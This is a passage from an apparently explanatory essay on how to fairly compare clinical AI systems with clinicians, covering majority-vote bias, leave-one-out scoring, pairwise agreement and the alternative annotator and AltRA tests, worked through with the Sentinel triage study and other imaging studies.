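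This bias worked against the algorithm, so correcting for it would not overturn a finding that the algorithm kept up with the ophthalmologists. But the study also favoured the algorithm in one way, because the experts who set the test standard had helped develop the algorithm, which may have learned some of their habits. Gulshan and colleagues called for a further test against a standard set by other people.

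Krause and colleagues scored three retina specialists against the consensus those specialists had reached, and scored three general ophthalmologists and an algorithm against the same consensus. The specialists' original grades had weighted kappas of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.91. The general ophthalmologists got 0.84, 0.80 and 0.82, and the algorithm got 0.84. The specialists had more training and helped set the standard, yet their scores show little advantage.

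Discussion may explain this, because it changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 of the 1,813 images, and a specialist's first grade counts as wrong if the group later abandoned it. *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases*, a 2023 study of 300 photographs, found a similar pattern. Five specialists' first gradings matched the final expert consensus 96.5% of the time for retinopathy that needed referral, but most of those matches were on healthy eyes. In the 45 photographs with referable disease, the specialists' first gradings identified it in 178 of 225 attempts (79.1%). The study's AI identified it in 44 of the 45, and the general ophthalmologists compared with the AI identified it in 41 (91.1%).

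Forty-five photographs are too few to support firm conclusions, but the part-whole effect alone would have pushed the scores the other way. The effect is probably strongest when researchers simply count votes, as in the Sentinel study. The 2023 study also reported the specialists' scores in a separate table and compared its AI with graders outside the panel, including the general ophthalmologists, which avoids the effect however large it is.

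### Separate panels and their cost

The most direct remedy is to recruit two groups of clinicians, one to set the standard and another to be compared with the AI. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) did this for the 500-examination test set of *CheXpert*, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Eight radiologists read every examination separately. The majority vote of five set the standard, and the researchers compared their model with the other three.

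The model did better than all three radiologists at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs, but it did not beat their majority vote on any of these. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, it beat two of the three. All three beat it on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The researchers ran no significance tests on these differences, and neither the radiologists nor the model saw the patients' histories or earlier X-rays. Still, the model and the three radiologists were scored against the same reference standard, which none of them had helped to set.

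Separating the panels did not remove all bias. Three of the five radiologists who set the test standard had also set the standard for the 200 examinations the team used to choose between versions of its model. The team therefore picked the versions that best matched three people who would later form a majority of the test panel. This probably helped the model only slightly, because most of the versions performed similarly, but a stricter design would have used five new radiologists.

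Other studies, large and small, have kept the clinicians being scored separate from those who set the reference standard. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), the Thai screening study, scored both its algorithm and its human graders against an international panel of retina specialists on 25,326 images. For referable disease, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 97%, compared with 74% for the graders, and a specificity of 96%, compared with 98%. *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* (2026) had 30 cases, and its standard was set by three physicians who took no part in the reading experiment.

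The main drawback is the number of clinicians needed. The *CheXpert* test set needed 4,000 readings, 1,500 of them only for the comparison. *Development and clinical application of deep learning model for lung nodules screening* (Cui, Ming and colleagues, 2020) used twelve radiologists. Three set the standard by majority vote, and the other nine read the same 582 lung scans. At their median of 1.71 minutes a scan, the nine spent roughly 150 hours on the comparison.

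A second difficulty is that researchers tend to give the most experienced people the job of setting the standard. The three experts in Cui and colleagues' study each had more than 20 years' experience, while some of the nine radiologists had little more than five. The nine averaged 83% sensitivity and 64% specificity, against 73% and 85% for the algorithm. Their lower specificity may partly reflect a real difference in skill and partly a different idea of what deserves a mark on the scan.

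For Sentinel, the extra work would have been modest. Three of the six clinicians rated each reading, so Kim and colleagues could have asked one of the other three to rate it too. That clinician and the agent would then have been scored against the same three-person vote on the same readings. This would have added 500 ratings, or about two and a half hours of work at the clinicians' median speeds. Kim and colleagues did collect 480 extra ratings to check whether clinicians gave the same answer when they saw a reading again.

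## Leave-one-out comparison of clinicians and the AI

Kim and colleagues reused their existing ratings in a leave-one-out comparison rather than recruiting a second panel, and this reversed the ranking of the clinicians and the agent. Against the ordinary majority vote, the clinicians matched the standard more often than the agent (81.9% vs. 69.4%). In the leave-one-out comparison, the agent matched it more often than the clinicians (75.5% vs. 71.7%). The 71.7% is pooled from the published counts, because Kim and colleagues report this score only for each clinician separately.

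### The procedure

Suppose Allen, Bell and Cruz have rated a set of readings, and so has an AI.

1. Set Allen's ratings aside.
2. Where Bell and Cruz chose the same level, treat that level as correct.
3. Drop every reading on which Bell and Cruz disagree.
4. Score Allen on the readings that remain, and score the AI on exactly the same readings.
5. Put Allen's ratings back, set Bell's aside, and repeat until each clinician has had a turn.

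In a larger panel, the standard is the majority vote of everyone except the clinician under test. Step 4 matters as much as step 2, because a clinician and an AI scored on different cases may get different scores even if they are equally good. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* similarly calls for several clinicians to apply the same criteria to the same cases in any comparison between clinicians and an AI judge.

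In the previous section's example of clinicians who are each right 80% of the time, Bell and Cruz agree on 680 of the 1,000 readings. They disagree on the other 320 (32%), which gave Allen his ten-point advantage and which drop out when his vote is set aside. Allen gives the same answer as the pair on 520 of the 680 (76.5%), and an AI that is also right 80% of the time matches the pair equally often.

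More generally, if the remaining two clinicians are each right with probability p, a rater who is right with probability q will score:

[qp² + (1 − q)(1 − p)²] / [p² + (1 − p)²]

As long as p is above one half, this score rises with q, so the more accurate rater scores higher. When each clinician was right 70% of the time, an AI that never made a mistake scored slightly below the clinicians against the ordinary majority. With the same accuracies, the AI scores 84.5% and the clinicians 63.8% in the leave-one-out comparison. The AI still scores below 100% because two clinicians sometimes make the same mistake.

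A larger panel loses fewer cases to ties. If five clinicians are each right 80% of the time and one is left out, the other four split evenly on 15.4% of cases. On the rest, the clinician left out agrees with their majority 78.1% of the time.

### Results for each Sentinel clinician

In the table, MD1 to MD3 are the physicians and NP1 to NP3 are the nurse practitioners. An exact match means choosing the same one of the four levels as the other two clinicians. The agent's scores in each row cover the same readings as the clinician's.

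| | Readings kept | Exact match: clinician | Exact match: agent | Emergencies found: clinician | Emergencies found: agent | Actionable found: clinician | Actionable found: agent | Over-triage: clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD1 | 154 | 74.0% | 78.6% | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 25 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 16.2% |
| MD2 | 135 | 79.3% | 71.9% | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 22 | 19 of 22 | 5.2% |
| MD3 | 153 | 78.4% | 77.1% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 16 of 26 | 23 of 26 | 10.5% |
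| NP1 | 161 | 66.5% | 73.3% | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 16 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 20.5% |
| NP2 | 149 | 58.4% | 76.5% | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 | 33.6% |
| NP3 | 143 | 74.8% | 75.5% | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 10.5% |
| All six | 895 | 71.7% | 75.5% | 24 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 107 of 154 | 140 of 154 | 16.3% |

The procedure dropped from 35.6% (NP1) to 46.0% (MD2) of a clinician's readings. On the remaining readings, the agent found more emergencies than each of the six clinicians, but only one or two more than anyone except NP2. Its over-triage rate was 18.9%, higher than the clinicians' pooled rate but lower than NP1's and NP2's. Its under-triage rate was about 5.6%, less than half the clinicians' rate of 12.0%.

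Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that the agent outperformed every individual clinician on both emergency and actionable sensitivity. This is wrong for actionable sensitivity, because NP2 found 20 of 21 actionable readings and the agent found 19 of the same 21. They acknowledge NP2's higher score in their results but repeat the claim in their conclusion. A difference of one reading doesn't show that NP2 was better at spotting actionable readings.

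Two physicians also beat the agent on exact matches. This is harder to see in the paper's main leave-one-out table, which compares each clinician with the agent's pooled score of 75.5%. The agent's scores on each clinician's own readings are in an appendix. MD2 was 3.8 points ahead of the pooled score but 7.4 points ahead of the agent on the same readings.

NP2 had both the highest over-triage rate and the lowest emergency sensitivity, probably because NP2 tended to choose "urgent" and almost never chose "emergency". The clinician who called only 2 of 250 readings emergencies must have been NP2, because each of the others correctly identified at least four emergencies.

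### Why some readings count three times

The 895 comparisons come from only 467 readings. When all three clinicians chose the same level, the reading contributes three comparisons, one for each clinician set aside, and that clinician always matches the other two. When the vote split two to one, the reading contributes only the comparison that sets aside the dissenter, who always differs from the other two. Setting aside either member of the majority would leave two clinicians who disagree. Readings on which all three chose different levels contribute no comparisons.

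The clinicians' pooled score therefore follows from the vote counts. The 214 unanimous readings give 642 comparisons, all matches, and the 253 two-to-one readings give 253 comparisons, all misses, so the score is 642 of 895, or 71.7%.

The "40 emergencies" likewise come from 24 readings, 8 unanimous and 16 split. Each unanimous reading counts three times, which gives the clinicians' 24 successes, and each split reading counts once, which gives their 16 misses. The agent's single miss must have been on a split reading, because a miss on a unanimous one would have appeared three times. It appears in NP1's row, so NP1 was the clinician who disagreed with the other two.

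In the published totals, the agent agreed with the majority on 324 of the 467 readings and made 676 matches in the 895 comparisons. Both totals can be right only if it matched 176 of the 214 unanimous readings (82.2%) and 148 of the 253 split ones (58.5%). Its score rose from 69.4% to 75.5% because it did better on the unanimous readings, and each of these counted three times as much as a split one. Its answers had not changed, so 75.5% is useful for comparing it with the clinicians but is a poor estimate of how often it would agree with them in practice.

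### Whether this weighting is fair

The comparison favors the AI on split readings, where the clinician being scored always disagrees with the reference but the AI can agree with it. It favors the clinicians on unanimous readings, where they always agree with the reference but the AI can disagree, and each of the AI's disagreements counts three times.

These advantages cancel out if the raters are exchangeable, meaning that nothing but their names distinguishes them in advance. The example of Dunn, the equally accurate clinician with no vote on the panel, shows why. Of the 1,000 two-way readings, Allen, Bell and Cruz are unanimous on 520 and split on 480, which gives 2,040 comparisons. The three clinicians match on 1,560 of them. Dunn loses about 326 matches by disagreeing with some of the unanimous answers, but gains about 326 by agreeing with the majority on split readings, so he also has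 1,560.

The agent lost 114 matches on unanimous readings and gained 148 on split ones. This net gain of 34 accounts for its entire lead on exact matches. A fourth clinician similar to the other three would have an expected net gain of zero.

Sentinel's clinicians were not very alike, though, and one unusual clinician affects the others' scores as well as their own. NP2 missed seven emergencies that the other two raters had both identified. Each of those readings counted as one miss for NP2 and dropped out when either of the other raters was set aside, so neither got credit for spotting the emergency. If NP2 had agreed on all seven, 15 emergencies would have been unanimous and 9 split. The clinicians' pooled sensitivity would have been 45 of 54, or 83%, instead of 60%. The agent would have scored 53 of 54, so its lead would have been 15 points instead of 37.

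*Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect on a much larger scale. It tested a system in which an AI screened out retinal photographs it judged negative and specialists read only the rest. Three retina specialists had separately graded all 6,904 photographs. The study compared each specialist's performance with and without the AI, using the other two specialists' agreement as the reference standard. This design was meant to reduce incorporation bias, which arises when the result under evaluation helps to set the standard.

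For age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the centre of the retina, the number of positive photographs depended heavily on who was left out.

| Specialist left out | Photographs dropped | Positive by the other two | Sensitivity without AI | Specificity without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 423 | 560 | 98.6% | 92.0% |
| Second | 583 | 854 | 64.6% | 99.7% |
| Third | 803 | 588 | 93.9% | 98.8% |

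Multiplying each specialist's sensitivity by the number of positives gives 552, the number of photographs that all three called positive. Their sensitivities therefore differed only because they missed different numbers of positives. The second specialist diagnosed the disease much less often than the other two. When that specialist helped set the standard, few photographs counted as positive, and the colleague being tested found nearly all of them. When the second specialist was left out of the standard, the other two agreed on 854 positives, 302 of which the second specialist had called negative.

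These figures can't show whether the second specialist missed disease or the other two reported disease that wasn't there. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes a similar difficulty in an audit of 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags mattered. The AI's measured accuracy therefore depended on whose judgement the researchers used. Leave-one-out comparison excludes a clinician's own rating from the reference standard used to assess them, but that standard is then based on only two colleagues' ratings.

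### The readings that drop out

Two clinicians who agree are more likely to be right than one clinician alone. In the example with 80% accuracy, the pair agrees on 680 readings and is wrong on 40 of them, or 5.9%. The error rate is this low partly because the pair gives no answer on the other 320, where the two disagree. In practice, clinicians also tend to disagree on hard cases, so the comparison leans towards easy ones.

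Park and colleagues could see this in their own data. Their AI sent 19.6% of all photographs to a specialist for possible macular degeneration, but only 13.5% to 16.8% of those on which the two reference specialists agreed. They warn that their results may overstate both the system's accuracy and the work it saves. They also calculated best and worst cases, in which every dropped photograph had been classified correctly or every one had been classified wrongly.

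The comparison on photographs dropped at most 11.6% of them for any specialist and disease, so the range of possible scores is fairly narrow. In the Sentinel study, 605 of the 1,500 possible comparisons (40.3%) dropped out. Counting these as all wrong or all right puts the agent's exact-match score between 45.1% and 85.4%, and the clinicians' between 42.8% and 83.1%. The leave-one-out scores describe the readings on which two clinicians agreed, and the counts give very little evidence of which rater did better on the others.

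Some of these losses were avoidable. If the remaining two clinicians chose "urgent" and "emergency", they agreed that the patient needed attention within a day, but Kim and colleagues treated this as disagreement and dropped the reading. The counts imply that all three clinicians wanted action on 32 readings but differed on the level. A leave-one-out comparison based only on whether the patient needed action would count each of these three times, always as a success for the clinicians, and would also include some of the three-way splits. The clinicians' actionable sensitivity would then be between 68% and 78%, compared with the reported 69.5%. The agent would still lead by 5 to 23 points, and its reported lead of 21 points is near the top of that range.

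Researchers can also break ties instead of dropping them. Guillot, Sauvet and colleagues (2019), in *Dreem Open Datasets*, had five technologists label each 30-second stretch of sleep recordings as one of five stages, such as deep or dreaming sleep. They scored each technologist against the consensus of the other four. When those four tied, the researchers used the stage chosen by the one who agreed best with their colleagues on that recording. Ties affected 7.3% of stretches in healthy volunteers and 9.9% in patients with sleep apnoea, so dropping them would have removed a noticeable share of the data.

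They also compared their algorithm with a panel of four technologists, the same size as the panel for each technologist. But the algorithm's panel was always the four who agreed best with their colleagues overall. Among the healthy volunteers, only the weakest technologist was compared with that same panel, while the panels for the others all included the weakest. The algorithm had also been trained on the consensus of the four selected technologists. It scored 89.9%, against an average of 86.5% for the technologists, and some of that gap probably comes from the choice of panel.

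### Sensitivity and the number of alarms

A rater who called every reading an emergency would find all 40 emergencies. Leave-one-out comparison doesn't prevent this, because it changes the reference standard but not the rater's threshold for raising an alarm. The agent called 56 readings emergencies and the majority vote called 24, so we should expect the agent to catch more emergencies than a typical clinician even if it were no better at telling them apart from other readings.

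The same is true of actionable readings. The agent wanted action on 33.2% of all 500 readings, while the published counts imply that the average clinician wanted action on between 22% and 25%. Kim and colleagues do not report how often each rater raised a false alarm in the leave-one-out comparison, but the counts limit the possible values. In 741 comparisons, the other two clinicians had agreed that no action was needed. The third clinician flagged 38 of these, a specificity of 94.9%. The agent flagged between 52 and 104, a specificity between 86.0% and 93.0%. The range is wide because up to half of the agent's 52 false alarms might have fallen on readings where all three clinicians agreed, and each of those would count three times.

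The agent caught 33 more of the 154 actionable comparisons than the clinicians did, and raised between 14 and 66 more false alarms. Many services would accept that trade-off, but a table of sensitivities leaves out the false alarms.

A low threshold for calling emergencies may not explain the agent's whole lead. One clinician called 16% of readings emergencies, more than the agent's 12.6%, yet no clinician found more than 80% of the emergencies in the comparison. This suggests the agent identified emergencies better than at least one clinician who called them more often, as judged by the other panel members. The evidence is weak because each clinician's score is based on only five to nine emergencies.

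Researchers can remove much of this problem by giving both raters the same number of attempts. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) did this for diagnoses. Three dermatologists had each listed up to three possible diagnoses for patients' photographs of their own skin. The study held out one dermatologist at a time and let each AI model offer only as many diagnoses as that dermatologist had listed. Without this cap, a model that always listed three would have had more chances to match a dermatologist who listed one.

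They also kept cases on which the remaining two dermatologists disagreed. A dermatologist's first choice counted as one point, the second as a half and the third as a third, and adding the two dermatologists' points gave a ranking of diagnoses. The best model's first choice matched the top of that ranking in 29.1% of cases, and the held-out dermatologist's in 28.6%. On a looser test, whether any of a rater's diagnoses appeared on either colleague's list, the dermatologists scored 74.4% and the model 68.4%.

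The study covered only 78 of 318 suitable cases, because the public data did not record which dermatologist gave which diagnosis and the researchers could reliably reconstruct this for only some cases. The 78 were harder than the rest. Researchers could still apply the cap to triage, for example by comparing the 20 readings a clinician called emergencies with the 20 the AI ranked most urgent. With Sentinel, this would require the agent to rank readings as well as sort them into four levels.

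### What the confidence intervals should count

Repeated readings make the data look larger than they are. The agent's 39 successes in 40 amount to 23 successes on 24 readings, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 99%. Treating them as 40 separate emergencies would narrow the interval to between about 87% and nearly 100%. Kim and colleagues give no intervals for their leave-one-out results.

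The agent's 3.8-point lead on exact matches is also less certain than one would expect from 895 comparisons. A rough calculation that treats each of the 467 readings as one piece of evidence gives a 95% interval from about 1 point in the clinicians' favour to about 9 points in the agent's. The reversal of the ranking is therefore good evidence that the ordinary comparison was misleading, but weak evidence that the agent matches clinicians better than they match one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a formal method for testing an AI against each human rater in turn.

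Even that interval is too narrow, because the 500 readings came from only 340 patients. Two readings from the same woman share a medical history and often a diagnosis, so an agent that misreads her records may get both wrong. Kim and colleagues list this as a limitation. Park and colleagues had the same problem, with 6,904 photographs from 2,593 patients, but could not correct for it because they no longer had the links between photographs and patients.

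If the data still show which readings belong to which patient, researchers can calculate a confidence interval by resampling whole patients. They draw patients at random from the study, allowing the same patient to be drawn more than once, and include all the readings for each patient drawn. They recalculate the scores, repeat this many times, and use the spread of the results to get the interval. For a leave-one-out comparison, they need to rerun the entire leave-one-out procedure on each draw, so that all the comparisons from one reading stay together.

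### The leave-one-out median in ConfTriage

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) used a different leave-one-out rule for lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that are occasionally cancerous. A language model estimates the probability that a nodule is malignant from a written description of it. If the model's confidence is too low, a separate neural network trained on the scans classifies the nodule instead. The researchers tested this system on a public collection of scans in which several radiologists had rated each nodule's likelihood of cancer from 1 to 5.

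For each radiologist, the researchers took the median of the remaining radiologists' ratings. A median below 3 counted as benign and one above 3 as malignant, and they dropped the nodule if the median was exactly 3. This keeps cases that Sentinel's rule would discard, but it accepts some labels that only one of two radiologists would support. For example, if the two remaining radiologists gave ratings of 2 and 5, the median is 3.5 and the nodule counts as malignant, although one of them thought it was probably benign. The rule also needs a scale on which averaging makes sense. The midpoint between "monitor" and "emergency" happens to be "urgent", but there is no level between "urgent" and "emergency".

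The system agreed with the standard in 91.5% of comparisons. The four radiologists' scores were 85.1%, 88.1%, 88.5% and 70.9%, but the collection does not track radiologists from one nodule to the next, so "reader 4" may be different people on different scans. The low fourth score therefore can't be traced to one weak radiologist, whereas Sentinel's table shows that NP2 in particular was reluctant to call emergencies.

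The radiologists' scores also cover different sets of nodules, with 611, 587, 494 and 357 comparisons, while the system's score covers all 2,049. Comparing 91.5% with 70.9% therefore breaks the rule that both raters should face the same cases. Pooled over the same 2,049 comparisons, the radiologists score about 84.3%, so the system's matched lead is about 7 points. Those comparisons came from 955 nodules, so they too repeat cases. Islam and colleagues calculated confidence intervals elsewhere in the study by resampling patients, but they give none for the comparison with radiologists.

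The system also used the panel's judgments. The language model read descriptions built from features that the collection's radiologists had rated, such as how sharp a nodule's edge was and whether it had spikes. Radiologists also use spikes and blurred edges to judge the likelihood of cancer. The researchers then adjusted the model's probabilities using other nodules labelled by the same collection's radiologists. Setting one radiologist's cancer rating aside kept that rating out of the standard, but the system still received descriptions that came from the people whose ratings it had to match.

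## Measuring agreement without a reference standard

Leave-one-out comparison still treats two clinicians' shared answer as correct, and in the Sentinel study it dropped 40% of the comparisons because the two clinicians disagreed. Pairwise agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer, doesn't treat anyone's answer as correct. Researchers calculate it for each pair of raters, then compare the pairs that include the AI with the pairs that contain only clinicians.

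Comparing raters in pairs removes the part-whole effect, because no rater is compared with a reference that includes their own answer. Against the ordinary majority vote, a perfect AI scored slightly below clinicians who were right 70% of the time. In pairs, the perfect AI agrees with each of these clinicians on 70% of two-way choices, while two of the clinicians agree with each other on 58%. If errors are independent and clinicians are right more than half the time, the more accurate rater always scores higher.

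### Pairs of raters in the Sentinel study

Three clinicians rated each of the 500 readings, so each reading gives three pairs of clinicians and three pairs of the agent with a clinician, for a total of 1,500 pairs of each kind. Kim and colleagues report that two clinicians chose the same level 59.7% of the time on average, and that the agent and a clinician did so 62.1% of the time. That is 895 matching clinician pairs and 932 matching agent-clinician pairs.

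The agent's lead of about 2.4 points is small. A rough calculation that treats each reading as independent gives a 95% interval from about half a point in the clinicians' favour to about 5.5 points in the agent's. Clinicians agreed with themselves on only 75.8% of the readings they saw more than once, so we should not expect two different people to agree on nearly everything.

Part of the agent's lead comes from NP2, the nurse practitioner who almost never chose "emergency". The agent agreed with NP2 on 50.4% of readings and with the other five clinicians on between 59.2% and 68.0%. Without NP2, the agent's average agreement rises to 64.5%. Based on the published counts, the other five clinicians' average agreement with one another was somewhere between 62.0% and 65.3%, so the agent could be up to 2.5 points ahead of them or nearly a point behind.

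The agent is slightly ahead on the four levels but slightly behind when raters only decide whether a reading needs action within a day, which determines whether anyone contacts the patient. On that decision, the agent and a clinician agree on 83.5% of pairs. Kim and colleagues do not report the matching figure for two clinicians, but their counts imply 84.3%. The fairest interpretation is that the agent agrees with these clinicians about as well as they agree with one another.

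An average like this can hide unusual individual answers. In the same counts, the agent matched at least one of the three clinicians on 432 readings and none on 68. On 38 of those 68, all three clinicians had chosen the same level. Pairwise agreement counts these 38 readings as 114 mismatched pairs, which doesn't show whether the agent noticed something that all three missed or was wrong.

### CheXNet and its four radiologists

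*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), a well-known early study, used a version of this method to compare radiologists with a neural network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Four radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years' experience, separately labelled a test set of 420 images. They saw only a frontal view and had no information about the patient. The test set had no reference standard, so the researchers scored each of the five raters, including the model, against each of the other four in turn.

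They used the F1 score, which for two raters is:

F1 = 2 × (images both call positive) / (images A calls positive + images B calls positive)

If two radiologists each report pneumonia on 100 images and 37 of these are the same images, their F1 is 0.37. The score ignores images that both call negative, which is useful when most images are negative and agreement on them is easy.

Each rater's final score was the average of four F1 scores. The radiologists scored 0.383, 0.356, 0.365 and 0.442, an average of 0.387, and the model scored 0.435. Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that the model detected pneumonia better than the average radiologist.

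F1 is usually described as a comparison between a test and the truth, but the formula gives the same result whichever rater is "A". The model's F1 against the first radiologist is therefore also the first radiologist's F1 against the model. One quarter of each radiologist's score comes from agreement with the model, and those four quarters are the same numbers that make up the model's own score. The published averages are enough to separate them. If x is the radiologists' average F1 with one another, then:

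0.387 = ¼ × 0.435 + ¾ × x

This gives x = 0.371. (The four individual scores, rounded slightly differently, give 0.370.) The model therefore exceeds the radiologists' agreement with one another by about 0.064, a third more than the 0.048 difference between the published averages.

With four human raters, this scoring always gives exactly three quarters of the true gap, so the mixing could not have changed who came out ahead. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested significance by repeatedly resampling the images, and reported a difference of 0.051 with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.084. Correcting the scoring would multiply every resampled difference by four thirds, so the interval would become about 0.007 to 0.112 and would still narrowly exclude zero.

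Their conclusion about detecting pneumonia is harder to support. The scores show that the model's labels overlapped with the radiologists' labels more than the radiologists' labels overlapped with one another. The F1 between the radiologists was 0.37, so they often reported pneumonia on different images and could not all have been right. One of the four radiologists also scored higher than the model.

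### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* gives a rule for deciding when an AI can stand in for a person, which CheXNet's comparison of averages does not. The test needs at least three annotators, the people who label the data. With Allen, Bell and Cruz as the annotators, it works as follows.

1. Set Allen's ratings aside.
2. On each case, give the AI a score equal to the share of the remaining raters whom it matches. With Bell and Cruz remaining, the score is 0, ½ or 1. Score Allen in the same way.
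3. Work out the share of cases on which the AI's score is at least as high as Allen's, and the share on which Allen's is at least as high as the AI's. A tie counts towards both.
4. Subtract a margin from Allen's share, because an AI is cheaper than Allen. Then use a statistical test to check whether the AI's share is reliably higher than what is left.
5. Do the same for Bell and for Cruz, and tighten the threshold for significance to allow for running several tests.
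6. Count the annotators whom the AI beat. If it beat at least half, it passes.

Unlike Sentinel's leave-one-out comparison, this test keeps the cases on which Bell and Cruz disagree, and gives half a point to anyone who matches either of them. On the Sentinel counts, the agent would be ahead of the clinician in 40 more of the 1,500 comparisons than it would be behind. Its lead would be 2.7 percentage points before any margin, so it would almost certainly pass.

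The researchers recommend a margin of 20 percentage points when the annotators are trusted experts, 15 for trained non-experts and 10 for crowd-workers, because experts cost more. With a 20-point margin, if Allen's share is 90%, the AI needs only to be reliably above 70%. The choice of margin strongly affects the result. In their own experiments, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset when the margin was below 5 points, and nearly every model passed when it was above 30. They also advise considering the consequences of mistakes and using a stricter pass mark where the stakes are high. That would apply to triage, since saving money on a clinician's time does not make a missed emergency any less harmful.

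An AI can also pass more easily when the human annotators are weak, because it has less to beat. The researchers warn about this, ask users to publish how well the annotators agreed with each other, and recommend a margin below 10 points when agreement was poor.

They tried the test with six language models of the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets, with tasks such as rating summaries and judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt wording. They estimate that 50 to 100 cases are usually enough for the test.

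The closest of the ten to clinical work was a set of 500 images of skin lesions, which undergraduates had scored for five features. The models did well on colour features, such as a bluish glow, and poorly on shape features, such as an irregular border. Overall, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six students and GPT-4o beat none. However, the comparison was with students, not dermatologists, and being able to replace a student at describing lesions does not show that a model can decide who needs a biopsy.

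*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to language models that graded students' answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of 103 grading criteria (87.4%), at least one combination of model and prompt passed, but only 42% of the 5,787 results were passes. The study tried about 56 combinations for each criterion, so the higher figure reflects the best of many attempts, and some criteria may have passed by luck. A hospital using the test should choose its model and prompt on one set of cases and run the test on another.

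### Labels from a changing pool of raters

The alternative annotator test requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person. Sentinel's data meet both conditions, but many medical datasets, such as the lung-nodule collection used in *ConfTriage*, do not.

Omar, Dror and colleagues published a version in *ALTRA-TEST* (November 2026) that needs only three or more labels per case, from any source. It tests how including the AI as a rater affects a panel's agreement.

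1. Draw cases at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the dataset.
2. For each case, pick three of the human labels at random. Make a copy of this panel in which the AI's label replaces one of the three.
3. Measure agreement across all the human panels, and again across all the mixed panels.
4. Subtract the human figure from the mixed figure, and add a margin equal to a tenth of the human panels' disagreement.
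5. Repeat this a few hundred times. The AI passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

The usual measure of agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters. If the human panels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is a tenth of that, 0.04, so a panel that includes the AI can fall to about 0.56 and still be within the margin. The margin shrinks as the human raters agree more, whereas the older test sets its margin by the type of annotator.

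Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data, where they knew the right answers and could make the AI more or less accurate than the people. With 200 cases, the test accepted 98% of the AIs that were more accurate and about 1% of those that were less accurate. At the same rate of wrong acceptances, it accepted more of the more accurate AIs than the alternative annotator test did.

They then ran it on 20 real datasets with 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) when each model used the prompting method that suited it best. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed at guessing the star rating of a restaurant review, and none passed at judging how persuasive an argument was. None of the 20 datasets concerns patient care.

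One dataset did have independent answers. It consists of small photographs of everyday things, such as animals and vehicles, and the average person labeled 94% of the 300 used correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Agreement was an excellent guide to accuracy here, but the people were nearly always right. It is a much less certain guide for clinicians who choose the same triage level only 60% of the time.

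Testing against a whole pool of raters can also hide disagreement with a group within it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool, but only one passed when tested separately within each of 13 demographic groups. Similar tests could check whether a triage agent agrees with physicians and with nurse practitioners separately. The Sentinel data could hardly support this, because only one of the 20 possible trios of clinicians consists entirely of physicians.

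### An AI that never raises an alarm

Most patients who send in home readings are fine on any given day, so an AI could agree with clinicians most of the time by always saying so. Suppose an AI that never recommended action within a day replaced the Sentinel agent. The clinicians wanted such action in 22% to 25% of their ratings, so the AI would agree with them on 75% to 78%. Two clinicians agree on 84.3%, so the AI would look only 7 to 9 points worse than a clinician, even though it would miss every patient who needed help.

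With yes-or-no answers and three raters per case, the alternative annotator test measures exactly this gap. The gap of seven to nine points is well within the 20-point margin for experts, so an AI that never raised an alarm would almost certainly pass. With the 10-point margin, the result would be uncertain.

The paper introducing the test acknowledges this problem with an example from its own data. On one question about the accuracy of summaries, most annotators had given the top mark to 89% of the summaries, so a model that always gave the top mark would pass. Mistral, one of the weaker models tested, nearly always gave the top mark. It passed and easily outscored stronger models, which gave the top mark only about 30% of the time.

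To correct this, they give more weight to cases with rare answers, so that the few readings on which the other clinicians wanted action count as much in total as the many on which they did not. The table shows the results of the tests for the never-alarm AI, using the Sentinel counts. The AltRA-Test row uses plain percentage agreement, which Omar and colleagues also tried, because it can be calculated directly from the counts.

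| Test | How far the AI trails | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test, expert margin | 7 to 9 points | 20 points | Passes |
| The same test, with rare answers weighted | About 22 points | 20 points | Fails narrowly |
| AltRA-Test, on plain agreement | 4 to 6 points | 1.6 points | Fails |

The AltRA-Test does better because its margin depends on how much the clinicians disagree. Omar and colleagues also simulated a model that always gave the most common answer. It passed only when agreement among the human raters was close to zero, and then in at most 32% of runs. They recommend using the test only when alpha among the human raters is at least 0.2.

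When problems are rarer, an AI that never flags anything can more easily agree with clinicians as often as they agree with one another. Suppose each clinician flags 5 readings in 100, and a colleague who sees a flagged reading also flags it only half the time. Two clinicians then agree on 95 readings in 100, and so do a clinician and the AI. In general, this AI agrees with clinicians at least as often as they agree with one another whenever a colleague would confirm no more than half of a clinician's flags.

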